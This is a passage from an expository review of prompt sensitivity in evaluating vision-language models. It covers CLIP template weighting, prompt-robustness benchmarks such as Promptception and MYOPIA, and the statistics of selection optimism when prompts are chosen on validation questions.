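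The history matters most for ImageNet, because researchers usually report accuracy on its validation images. If the developers tuned on those same images, some of the 80 templates' advantage could come from quirks of the images. Tests on other images suggest that this effect is small and that most of the advantage holds for ImageNet-like pictures in general. Allingham and colleagues also tested ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images that other researchers collected for the same classes. Switching from class names alone to the hand-written set raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 4.4 points on ImageNet and 3.9 points on ImageNet-V2. Volkov and colleagues found a similar pattern with SigLIP 2, where averaging the seven templates raised accuracy over class names alone by about 1.6 points on the validation images and 1.4 points on the much larger training set.

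Evaluators who test a new model with CLIP's prompt templates benefit from the labels that CLIP's developers used to tune them, even if they look at no labels and do no prompt search themselves. OpenCLIP's *zero shot metadata*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source version of CLIP, lists the 80 templates as a ready-made set. It also offers a subset of seven, taken from an OpenAI notebook, as a compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation. Volkov and colleagues treat seven hand-written templates as the standard setup.

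### Weighting templates without labels

The label-free method of Allingham and colleagues, which scores each template by how well the test images match their best-fitting class, is an attempt to replace that manual work. The score for template *p* is

$$s_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_k \left[ u_n \cdot v_{p,k} - \frac{E^{\text{train}}_{p,k} + E^{\text{test}}_{p,k}}{2} \right]$$

where *u*ₙ is the embedding of test image *n* and *v*ₚ,ₖ is the embedding of class *k* in template *p*. The two *E* terms are that text's average similarity to a sample of public training images and to the test images.

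The training-set average corrects for words that are common in captions, and the test-set average corrects for words that match something common in the test images but irrelevant to the classes. For example, pictures in Sun397, a dataset of places, often contain people, so templates with the word "person" score well although no class is about people. Suppose a "person" template has a typical best match of 0.30 and an average match of 0.28, while a satellite template has 0.27 and 0.22. The "person" template scores higher before the average is subtracted, but afterwards it has 0.02 and the satellite template has 0.05.

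The weights also have to favor good templates strongly enough. For any one dataset, only a few of the 247 templates in the pool scored highly, and the many poor ones could together distort the weighted average. Using the scores directly as weights gave ViT-B/16 an average accuracy of 66.18% over 16 datasets, barely above the 66.06% from weighting all templates equally. Passing the scores through a softmax, the exponential formula CLIP uses to turn similarities into probabilities, raised the average to 67.44%. The bias correction accounts for about half a percentage point of that figure.

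The highest-scoring templates make sense. For Resisc45, a dataset of aerial images, the top of the list consists of satellite photos and satellite views. For ImageNet-R it is mostly drawings, sketches and paintings. The accuracy results for ViT-B/16 are less uniform:

| Dataset | Class name | "A photo of {}." | Hand-written set | Whole pool, equal weights | Label-free weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
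| ImageNet | 63.9% | 66.4% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 46.9% | 47.9% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 53.4% |
| Oxford Flowers | 63.6% | 66.8% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| Oxford Pets | 81.4% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 80.9% | 86.8% |
| Average of 11 specialised datasets | 65.7% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 69.0% | 70.7% |

The label-free weights beat the hand-written sets on six of the 11 specialised datasets and tie with them on average. The method struggles on Flowers. OpenAI's file has a single template for Flowers, "a photo of a {}, a type of flower.", whereas the pool is full of generic ones. The method gave the few flower templates high weights, but most of its top templates were still generic.

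The comparison also depends partly on labels. The pool came from the hand-written sets for CLIP and LiT, so it already contained the products of manual tuning. When Allingham and colleagues added 179 templates written by ChatGPT, the method still beat the hand-written set, but the original templates remained in the pool. They also tested a version that drops all templates below a threshold, and they used labels to choose the thresholds with the best average accuracy from ten candidates. Over all 16 datasets, this version reached 67.73%, against 67.44% without a threshold and 67.29% for the hand-written sets. It beat the hand-written sets on average for all eight CLIP and LiT models in the study, while the version without a threshold did so for five. Without labels to choose a threshold, automatic weighting thus roughly matches a year of manual tuning, which is still useful to someone with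 a new dataset and no labels.

### Weights for each class or each image

One set of template weights per dataset can't suit every class. As Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARPRT*, "an aerial view of" suits an airport but not an apple. Their method weights each template separately for each class. It first compares every unlabelled image with every combination of template and class, and provisionally assigns the image to the class in the best-matching combination. It then weights a template for a class by how well the two together match the images assigned to that class. They report that this consistently outperforms shared weights on ten specialised benchmarks and on ImageNet and its variants.

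Using separate template weights for each class carries some risk. With 247 templates and 1,000 classes, there would be 247,000 weights to estimate instead of 247. The provisional labels also come from the model itself, so if it often confuses two classes, the wrong images will influence the weights of both.

Volkov and colleagues estimated how much the choice of template could raise accuracy by using the true labels to pick the best template for each class. SigLIP 2's ImageNet accuracy rose from about 85% to 89.96%. This is an upper bound, because they picked and scored the templates on the same images, with only 50 per class. Some of the gain comes from agreeing with wrong labels rather than from better recognition. For the class "polecat", the origami template reached 84% and the next best reached 52%, although the dataset has no pictures of origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that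 class have the correct label, so a template that scores 84% must be agreeing with many wrong ones.

In 2022, Shu, Nie and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning, which replaces the template's fixed wording with numbers that an optimiser adjusts for each test image, so that the model's predictions are confident and consistent across altered versions of the image, such as different crops. The method needs no labels or other test images, but it requires an optimisation run for every prediction. *No Labels Needed* (2025) instead uses CLIP to select images whose class seems clear, then trains a small classifier on them using features from a separate vision model. This method also needs no labels, but it trains on images from the benchmark, so its score measures something different from what CLIP can do with a well-worded template.

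### Random prompts in a kidney-cancer model

All these methods produce a single accuracy, which doesn't show how much the result depended on the wording. The same is usually true of medical models. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025), for example, includes a pathology model that merges four fixed templates, such as "histopathology image of {}", into one embedding per class. This is a reasonable way to get a stable prediction, but a hospital that phrased its prompts differently couldn't use the score to predict its own accuracy.

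Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer*, directly measured how results depend on the prompt. Their model, RenalCLIP, matches kidney CT scans with text, and one of its zero-shot tasks is telling malignant masses from benign ones. The team combined 20 sentence templates with five phrases for each class to make 100 prompts per class, and evaluated the model in two ways.

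In the main evaluation, a scan's score for a class is its highest similarity to any of that class's 100 prompts. The team reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one, for which guessing gives 0.5. On a public collection of 425 patients, RenalCLIP reached an AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.664 and 0.605 for two general CT models.

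The second evaluation draws one prompt at random for each class, without using labels, and computes the AUC over all patients with that pair. It repeats this, for example 1,000 times, drawing from 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs. Tao and colleagues report the mean AUC and a 95% interval. The mean estimates the AUC a user would get by picking from these wordings without any tuning, and the interval indicates how much the choice matters.

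Which model did better sometimes depended on the evaluation. The team compared the full RenalCLIP with a version that started from their specially trained image encoder but not their specially trained text encoder. The full model did better when each class used its best-matching prompt, but the other version did slightly better with random prompts. The first result alone would have made the text encoder's training look like a plain improvement. Tao and colleagues suggest that this training, which used radiology reports, may have made the model more sensitive to phrasing.

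The interval from random prompts covers only the wordings that the team included, and 20 templates by the same people may resemble each other more than prompts from 20 different hospitals would. It also keeps the patients fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having a small sample. That uncertainty can be large, because only 14 of the 425 patients in the public collection had benign masses. When the team fine-tuned RenalCLIP for the same task and resampled the patients, the 95% interval for its AUC on this collection ran from 0.54 to 0.81.

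## Prompt wording in models that write their answers

With a model like CLIP, the prompt can only change the text embeddings that the model compares with the image. The wording may also lead a model that writes its answers to reason first, follow a hint or answer in a different form. Some of these changes affect how well the model solves the problem, while others affect only the form of its answer.

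| What the wording changes | Example | Ability or format? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model reasons before answering | "Think step by step before answering." | Ability: the model may solve problems that it can't solve at once |
| Whether a program can read the answer | "Respond only with: 'LETTER' of the best answer choice." | Format, if the model fails only to write the answer as requested |
| How the options are labelled and placed | "(A) Composition" instead of "A. Composition" | Mostly format |
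| Whether there is a misleading hint | "Historically, 70% of similar questions have had option C as the answer." | Neither: it tests how far the model relies on the prompt over the image |

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested all four wordings among 61 prompts for multiple-choice questions about images and videos. One of their benchmarks was MMMU-Pro, the harder successor to MMMU. The developers of MMMU-Pro had already measured how much reasoning adds to the score.

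### MMMU-Pro with and without reasoning

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) revised MMMU after users reported that language models could answer some of its questions without the images. Some questions didn't depend on their image, and in others models could infer the answer from the options.

The team first gave the questions, without images, to four open language models, ten times each. A model counted as able to answer a question if it got it right more than five times, and the team discarded the questions that at least three of the four models could answer. It then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject. Human experts working with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 multimodal model, raised the usual number of options from four to ten. They also removed 70 questions with no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730. Finally, annotators made a second version of every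 question as a photograph or screenshot, so that the model gets the question, options and picture in a single image with no separate text.

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation split, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two. Across all the models tested, this average was 16.8 to 26.9 points below the MMMU score. Part of the drop from four options to ten occurs because guesses are right less often. Random choice gets 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with ten. If GPT-4o answered 53% of the questions correctly without guessing and chose at random on the rest, it would score 64.7% with four options and 59% with ten. Its actual score with ten options was five points lower, which suggests that the added options also misled it.

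The team ran each model with a direct prompt, which asked only for the option letter, and a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked for the answer on the last line. On the ten-option questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% with the direct prompt and 55.0% with chain of thought. Most models improved, but LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained very little and VILA-1.5-40B did much worse.

Claude's gain reflects ability, because the chain-of-thought prompt contains no information about the answers and only lets the model write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. A model that has to give its answer letter immediately can't do this, which is a disadvantage on an accounting or engineering problem. VILA's loss is harder to classify. Yue and colleagues suggest that VILA had trouble following instructions and may also have failed to keep to the answer format, so its lower score could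 reflect worse reasoning, unreadable answers or both.

The main MMMU-Pro results give the higher of each model's two scores. This avoids penalising Claude for a prompt that prevents reasoning, or VILA for a prompt that requires reasoning. It also means every published score is the better of two attempts on the test questions themselves.

### Sixty-one prompts on three benchmarks

Ismithdeen and colleagues tested eight open-source models, including three sizes of InternVL2.5 (1, 8 and 38 billion parameters), and two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Besides MMMU-Pro, they used MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions chosen because they require the image, and MVBench, which has 4,000 questions about videos. They ran two of the open-source models on MMStar only. All evaluations were zero-shot, and the content of the questions and images stayed the same.

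The 61 prompts fall into 15 categories. Some change the layout, for example by relabelling the options, moving the instruction or formatting everything as JSON. Others contain spelling mistakes, ask for reasoning, assign the model a role, threaten penalties or offer a tip of $100. Two of the prompts apply only to videos, which leaves 59 for the image benchmarks.

The baseline prompt lists the options as A to D and adds "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." The researchers compare its score with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of the prompt scores and averages the rest. The table gives some of the results, with MMMU-Pro in its four-option version:

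| Model and benchmark | Baseline | Trimmed mean | Lowest prompt | Highest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMMU-Pro | 53.5% | 57.8% | 39.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 58.3% | 57.0% | 18.3% | 65.9% |
| InternVL2.5-38B, MMMU-Pro | 59.3% | 57.9% | 52.9% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, MMMU-Pro | 43.1% | 43.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| InternVL2.5-1B, MMStar | 50.0% | 43.6% | 28.7% | 51.3% |

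Which model looks better depends on the column. InternVL2.5-38B leads GPT-4o by almost six points with the baseline prompt, but their trimmed means are practically equal, and GPT-4o leads by eight points when each model gets its best prompt. A benchmark that gives every model the same plain prompt can therefore favour one model, and here it favours the open one, InternVL2.5-38B.

Ismithdeen and colleagues summarise the effect as deviations of up to 15% for certain prompts and models. GPT-4o's best prompt is consistent with this, scoring 14.5 points above the baseline, but some prompts lower scores by far more. Many of these large drops come from prompts that no careful evaluator would use. The researchers classify 18 of the 61 prompts as negative, meaning misleading or adversarial, although this group also includes some harmless long prompts. One negative prompt tells the model to act as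 a careless student who makes frequent mistakes. The range from the lowest score to the highest therefore exaggerates how much two competent evaluators' results would differ. On the image benchmarks, the trimmed mean removes only the six lowest-scoring prompts, so it can still include several bad ones.

The researchers conclude that open models do best with short, plain prompts, while proprietary models usually do better with other prompts than with the baseline. Gemini on MMMU-Pro is an exception among the proprietary results. To save money, the researchers tested the two proprietary models on only 100 videos, so their video results are less precise. At an accuracy of 59%, the standard error is almost five percentage points.

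### Reasoning allowed by a format instruction

GPT-4o's score on MMMU-Pro varied widely across five prompts that differ only in how they request the answer:

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Respond only with the letter of the best choice | 52.7% |
| Respond only with the correct option, in a set format | 53.2% |
| "Best Choice: LETTER" | 59.0% |
| Answer in the format "Answer: LETTER" | 61.3% |
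| Put "Answer: LETTER" on the last line of the response | 66.2% |

None of these prompts mentions reasoning, but the first two rule it out, while the last implies that other text may come before the answer. GPT-4o's score with the last prompt is almost the same as the 66.5% it reached when told to think step by step. Gemini shows the same pattern, scoring 55.7% when it may give only the letter and 65.8% when the answer goes on the last line. Unreadable answers can't explain much of the difference, because in a manual check of GPT-4o's responses on MMStar, the extracted letter matched the one a human would have inferred 99.3% of the time. The change of format therefore raises scores mainly by letting the model reason.

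The same comparison casts doubt on Ismithdeen and colleagues' advice to threaten proprietary models with penalties to improve their performance. GPT-4o did score 59.6% to 62.0% with their four penalty prompts, well above the baseline. But the baseline tells the model to answer directly, while the penalty prompts ask for the "Answer: LETTER" format. GPT-4o scored 61.3% with that format and no threat, so the threats seem to have added little or nothing.

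The study also finds step-by-step prompts ineffective for open models, but it didn't test this fairly. The researchers had noticed that proprietary and open models responded differently to the answer instructions, so they used a different one for each group. The step-by-step prompt for a proprietary model asks for the answer on the last line, while the version for an open model tells it to think step by step and then respond only with the letter. A model that follows the second instruction can't write out its reasoning. All the models did receive the last-line prompt without the step-by-step request, and with it InternVL2.5-38B scored 57.7%, slightly below its baseline of 59.3%. Being allowed to write more wasn't enough to help this model, but the study doesn't show what effect a consistent request for reasoning would have had.

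Reasoning can also lower accuracy when the scoring program can read every answer. *ActionLens* (2026), a benchmark of questions about actions and interactions, compares direct answers with two kinds of reasoning prompt on 1,194 questions. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 60.4% when it answered directly, 58.2% when it reasoned step by step and 56.4% when it first made a plan. On questions about interactions, the larger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 76.4% to 39.6% with the planning prompt. The program extracted a valid answer from every response, so formatting clearly didn't cause the losses. However, the evaluators limited the reasoning to 512 tokens, which may have been too short for some questions. Reasoning helped both models judge where someone was looking.

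### Answers that a program can't read

Formatting errors explain some of the worst results for small models. Many of the Promptception prompts for open models use `$LETTER` as a placeholder for the answer. InternVL2.5-1B sometimes copied the placeholder instead of replacing it with A, B, C or D. When the prompt told the model to act as a seasoned politician, this error reduced its accuracy on MMStar from 50.0% to 28.7%. A penalty prompt had the same effect on MVBench, where its accuracy fell from 60.6% to 37.0%.

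To extract an answer, the researchers first use a program that looks for a letter. If it finds none, GPT-4o mini tries to infer the intended option from the response. Neither method can recover an answer from a copied placeholder. The low score shows a weakness in following instructions, which would matter to someone building a product on the model, but it doesn't show that the model became worse at understanding images.

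GPT-4o had a different problem with the placeholder. It refused to answer on safety grounds more often when the dollar sign was present, so the researchers removed the sign from all its prompts. They also excluded its remaining refusals from the accuracy calculation but counted other models' unreadable answers as wrong. The comparison between models depends on these choices as well as on the prompts.

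In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity in text-only models comes from rigid scoring. They wrote 12 prompt templates and scored seven models in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the first method takes the option the model gives the highest probability, so the model never writes a response. In the second, the model writes an answer and another language model judges whether it matches the correct one.

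With the first method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates on a set of science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge.

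This shows that an evaluator can mistake a scoring problem for an unstable model. But some of the improvement may come from letting the model write, which only the second method does, rather than from the change in judging. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. The annotators found that Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates on only 52% of 50 hard science questions from GPQA Diamond. Scoring also doesn't explain GPT-4o's 13.5-point swing on MMMU-Pro, since nearly all its answers were readable.

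### Labels, positions and extra options

Changing how the answer options are laid out usually affects scores less than allowing the model to reason. With options labelled "A.", "(A)" and "Option A:", InternVL2.5-38B scored 59.3%, 59.5% and 59.3% on MMMU-Pro, and GPT-4o scored 53.5%, 54.2% and 56.2%.

The effect was larger on videos. InternVL2.5-8B scored 68.3% on MVBench with the baseline prompt, 70.8% with brackets around the letters and 71.5% with the instruction before the question. The 38B model gained about three points from the same changes. MVBench has 4,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points and these gains are probably real. They may reflect which layouts the models saw most often in training. But no layout was best everywhere. The "Option A:" layout raised InternVL2.5-8B's score on MVBench but lowered it by 2.6 points on MMMU-Pro.

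These changes don't alter the question or the evidence, so a gain from them is only a weak sign that the model understands the subject better. They can still change how models rank. Hua and colleagues report that replacing letters with numbers reversed the order of four open text models on the same science benchmark.

One Promptception prompt changes the task by adding options to answer "Not sure", say that the evidence is insufficient or promise to answer later. The scoring treats all three as wrong. Molmo-7B often chose one of the first two on MMStar, and its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 34.1%. Without these options, a model that can't determine the answer may still guess it correctly. The drop therefore doesn't mean that Molmo recognised less in the images, and in some uses admitting uncertainty would be an advantage.

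### Hints and bad instructions

The false claim that the answer to 70% of similar questions was option C affected some models much more than others. Another prompt in the same category is harmless, with a promise of more context later and a request for the best answer so far. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.4% with the harmless prompt and 40.9% with the false statistic, while GPT-4o scored 57.3% and 56.7%. Both GPT-4o scores are well below its best, but the false statistic itself seems to have made almost no difference to that model.

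The instruction to act as a careless student produced the opposite pattern. It left LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on MMMU-Pro unchanged at 43.1% but lowered GPT-4o's to 39.6% and Gemini's to 18.3%. With 1,730 questions, Gemini's score is too far below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing to be chance, so the model must often have recognised the right answer and avoided it. The low score shows that Gemini followed the instruction, and is some evidence that it knew the answers.

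Less obvious cues in a prompt can also affect a model's answers. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tests pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions about the same image. When the visual evidence was weak, large proprietary models tended to answer yes to both, agreeing with whatever each question suggested. The paper also reports that a tag marking where the answer should go helped models such as GPT-4o, and that accuracy fell only slightly when up to 75% of the visual evidence was covered. A prompt can therefore raise a score without improving how the model uses the image. Testing the same prompt with the image hidden would help evaluators detect this.

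### Ten paraphrases on traffic signs

Promptception's range includes sabotage, so it isn't a good measure of the effect of ordinary rewording. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) provides a better one. It tests whether a decision tree helps a multimodal model classify images. With a tree, the model answers a series of simple questions, each of which rules out some of the classes. In the zero-shot alternative, it picks a class directly from the full list.

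The main results favour the zero-shot prompt in all 12 combinations of four datasets and three models. These results use one zero-shot prompt per dataset, but the team also tested ten paraphrases at temperature 0.7. They differ in tone and length, and all ask for the same thing, the number of a class. The results for 901 photographs of German traffic signs, in 43 classes, are striking:

| Model | Published prompt | Mean over prompts | Lowest prompt | Decision tree |
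|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.14% | 59.67% | 45.84% | 57.71% |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B Vision | 37.07% | 16.57% | 5.99% | 33.19% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 47.06% | 35.84% | 5.55% | 24.64% |

For all three models, the published prompt scored highest among the prompts that were run in full. Two of GPT-4o's ten runs stopped early, after 78 and 108 images. The published scores are 11 to 21 points above the means.

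With the published prompt, LLaMA's zero-shot classification beats the tree by 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 7.3), but that interval accounts only for the choice of images. With each of the other nine prompts, LLaMA scored between 6% and 23%, well below the tree's 33%, so the tree does better when the scores are averaged over the prompts. Zero-shot classification with GPT-4o and Qwen-VL Max still beats the tree on average, although it loses to the tree in four of GPT-4o's eight complete runs and three of Qwen's ten.

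The reversal has limits. The team tested only one wording for the tree's questions, and other wordings might have raised or lowered its score. LLaMA's tree accuracy is also unstable. At temperature 0 it falls to 6.33%, well below the 23.86% that the published zero-shot prompt reaches. Still, the paraphrases show that a small difference between two methods can depend entirely on prompt wording, which the main table does not vary.

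Mesabah and colleagues report all of this themselves and don't describe choosing the published prompt for its score. On CIFAR-10's object photographs, that prompt was about average for GPT-4o and second worst for LLaMA. But on traffic signs, the published numbers are the same as if the team had searched for the best prompt on the test images.

Qwen scored between 45.8% and 47.1% with seven of its ten prompts, a spread within the margin of error, and 5.6%, 11.9% and 17.3% with the other three. A gradual loss of recognition would probably produce some scores in between. The team considers such sudden drops more consistent with a failure to follow the answer format, and it scores unreadable responses as wrong. If that is right, Qwen's mean of 35.84% combines seven prompts that work about equally well with three that mostly fail, and doesn't describe its typical performance with any of them.

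Chain-of-thought prompting helped much less here than it did on exam questions. It beat the published zero-shot prompt in only three of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, each tested on 100 images. It did worse for all three models on traffic signs, but raised LLaMA's score on handwritten digits from 59.3% to 71.0%. Small differences mean little with so few images, but the results show that a prompt that works well for college problems is not a safe default for recognising objects.

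### Sensitivity of newer models

Tests of newer models suggest that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning now has only a small effect. *MMPCBench* (2026), which measures whether models notice errors in their inputs without being given a hint, compares three equivalent prompts (the original, a formal version and a short one) on 300 questions. It tests three models, including Gemini-3-Pro and the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B. Neither of the benchmark's two scores changed by more than three points for any model, and the models' ranking stayed the same. With a sample of that size, shifts of three points could be due to chance.

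*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026) compares two prompts on meme interpretation and finds differences of up to about four points in either direction, so neither prompt was consistently better. Repeated runs with the same prompt varied by less than one point, so the wording had some effect.

These studies don't repeat earlier prompts on the same questions, so they can't show exactly how much sensitivity has fallen. Some older models were also stable under mild changes. For example, InternVL2.5-38B was stable when the option labels changed. A built-in reasoning mode doesn't reliably remove sensitivity to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's behaviour by giving them paraphrases of the same task. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1 more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases, but comparisons using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL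 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no consistent benefit.

Substantive instructions can still have large effects. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, tested four chat products on seven eye charts. Six of the charts show 61 copies of the letter E, each pointing in one of four directions, and the model has to name the direction of each. One prompt includes a rule for working out the direction from the position of the letter's spine, and the other leaves the rule out. The table shows how many percentage points the rule added to accuracy in the products' fast and thinking modes:

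| Product | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | +24.9 | +3.8 |
| GPT | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| Claude | −8.3 | −9.4 |
| Gemini | −7.6 | −12.9 |

Thinking mode made the rule almost unnecessary for Grok, which reached 94.7% without it. GPT already read the charts well in both modes, so the rule could add little. The rule hurt Gemini's performance more in thinking mode than in fast mode. These results are less precise than one would expect from the study's 50,420 individual judgements. When all the letters on a chart pointed the same way, a model usually gave the same direction for every letter, so one wrong decision could produce 61 errors.

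The rule's effect also depended on how evaluators accessed the model. In an earlier test on the same charts, Claude's accuracy through the API was 98.6% with the rule and 50.1% without it. In the chat product, the rule lowered Claude's accuracy.

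## What happens when a prompt is chosen on validation questions

Rewording a prompt can move a model's accuracy by several points, and the best wording for one model may be a poor one for another. Evaluators who want a fair score therefore have good reason to try several prompts. They usually proceed like this:

1. Fix the model, the decoding settings and the answer-extraction program.
2. Write *K* candidate prompts.
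3. Run the model with every candidate on the same *n* validation questions and compute each accuracy.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest accuracy.
5. Run the model with that prompt on the test questions and report the result.

Some evaluators stop after step 4 and report the best prompt's validation score. Others read the model's wrong answers, write new candidate prompts in response and go back to step 3, perhaps many times.

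The winning prompt may lead because it suits the model and the benchmark better, for instance by leaving room for reasoning. If so, it will also do better on new questions of the same kind. But it has probably been lucky too, because the validation questions happened to include unusually many that the model gets right with that wording. This luck produces selection optimism, the amount by which the winner's score on the questions used to pick it exceeds its expected score on new ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the same point about models. If researchers keep choosing the model with the lowest error on a test set, that error will understate the true one, "sometimes substantially".

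Step 5 removes the optimism, since the test questions had no part in the choice, but the real gain from choosing a better prompt remains. If the chosen prompt is truly three points better than the average prompt on questions like MMMU's, its test score will be about three points higher. Two evaluators can therefore follow the procedure correctly and still get different test scores for the same model, because one searched harder for a good prompt.

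### The optimism of ten equally good prompts

Selection optimism is easiest to calculate when there is no real gain to find. Suppose all *K* prompts have the same true accuracy *p*. The measured accuracy of prompt *k* is then

$$s_k = p + c + \eta_k$$

where *c* is luck that all the prompts share because they face the same questions, and *η*ₖ is the prompt's own luck. An easy set of questions raises *c*. The total luck, *c* + *η*ₖ, has a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the score, *SE*. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, shared luck makes up a fraction ρ of the variance. Each prompt's own luck makes up the other 1 − ρ, so its standard deviation is *SE* × √(1 − ρ).

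Since *p* and *c* are the same for every prompt, the one with the highest score is simply the one with the most luck of its own. Statisticians know how large the highest of *K* independent draws from a standard normal distribution is on average. This constant, κ, is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Shared luck averages out to zero, so the expected optimism is

$$\text{optimism} \approx \kappa_K \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

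On MMMU's 900 validation questions, a model with 56% accuracy has a standard error of 1.65 points. If the scores of ten prompts were unrelated, the winner's score would be too high by 1.54 × 1.65 = 2.5 points on average. With ρ = 0.7, √(1 − ρ) is 0.55 and the average excess falls to 1.4 points. At this accuracy, a correlation of 0.7 means that one prompt is right and the other wrong on about 15% of questions, compared with 49% if their results were unrelated.

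| Equally good prompts tried | Optimism at ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The optimism grows slowly with the number of prompts. At ρ = 0.7, trying a hundred prompts instead of ten adds less than a point. The optimism shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions would halve it.

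These figures are averages, and a single search can turn out differently. With ten prompts and ρ = 0.7, the shared luck has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, as large as the optimism. In roughly one search in six, the questions would be hard enough to put the winner's validation score below its true accuracy. An evaluator who sees no drop from validation to test therefore can't conclude that the selection had no effect.

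### Prompts that really differ

Usually some prompts are better than others. As an illustration, suppose their true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ = 2 points. The measured scores now vary for two reasons, real differences and each prompt's own luck, and the winner's expected lead over the average prompt is

$$\text{lead} \approx \kappa_K \sqrt{\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\,SE^2}$$

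The fraction of this lead that is real equals the fraction of the variance that comes from real differences:

$$h = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (1-\rho)\,SE^2}$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses an equivalent split and traces it to animal and plant breeding. When a breeder selects the cows with the highest milk yield, their daughters yield more milk than average, but by a smaller margin than their mothers did, because some of the mothers' lead was not heritable.

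With ten prompts, 900 questions and ρ = 0.7, the real variance is 4 and the variance from luck is 0.3 × 1.65² = 0.82. The square root of their sum is 2.20, so the winner's measured score is 1.54 × 2.20 = 3.4 points above the average prompt's. The real part of this lead is 4 / 4.82 = 83%, or 2.8 points, and the other 0.6 points are optimism. Real differences between prompts reduce the optimism from 1.4 to 0.6 points because a better prompt can win with less luck.

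This division depends heavily on the number of validation questions. In the next table, that number varies while the ten prompts, the correlation and the real spread stay the same. The normal approximation is rough for 16 questions.

| Validation questions | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.9 points | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 900 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
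| 10,500 | 3.1 | 3.1 | under 0.1 |

An evaluator who chooses a prompt on few validation questions gets an inflated score and a worse prompt than more questions would give. A search on 16 questions appears to gain 11 points but actually gains less than one.

An evaluator who has kept the mark for every prompt on every question can estimate how much of the variance in measured scores comes from luck and how much from real differences between prompts. The variance due to luck is half the variance of the difference between two prompts' marks, divided by the number of questions. In the illustration, disagreement on 15% of 900 questions gives 0.82. The measured scores have a variance of 4.82, which leaves 4 for real differences. Hu and Tang tried a correction of this kind on searches with 16 questions. The winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was on average 5.0 points too large.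 After correction, the average advantage was within 0.6 points of the advantage on held-out questions, though the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

The scores of real prompts don't follow a normal distribution. Often most prompts do about equally well and a few fail badly, as when Qwen-VL Max scored about 46% on traffic signs with seven paraphrases and below 18% with three. The failing prompts make σ large but are never selected. The winner comes from a group of nearly equal prompts, and its small lead within that group may be mostly luck. Hu and Tang also found that the normal model overstates the real fraction when a few candidates are very bad.

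When a measured lead is large, the formula for equally good prompts is still useful because it gives roughly the most that luck could contribute. The best of 59 prompts for GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro scored ten points above the trimmed mean. With 1,730 questions and ρ = 0.7, luck would account for about 1.5 of those points if all the prompts were equally good, and for less if they were not, so most of the lead would remain on new questions.

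### Five labelled examples

The dispute over choosing prompts with labelled data began with text-only language models. Researchers presented the few-shot results of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors as learning from very little data, but many of them had used much larger labelled sets to choose the wording around the solved examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) called this "tuned few-shot learning". They tested "true few-shot learning", in which the evaluator has only the few examples.

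Their main test was LAMA, a benchmark of factual recall in which a model completes sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covers 41 relations, such as place of birth. For each relation, the team had up to 16 wordings, some written by hand, some taken from Wikipedia and some made by translating a prompt into another language and back. They tested nine models with between 82 million and 175 billion parameters, giving each one five solved examples.

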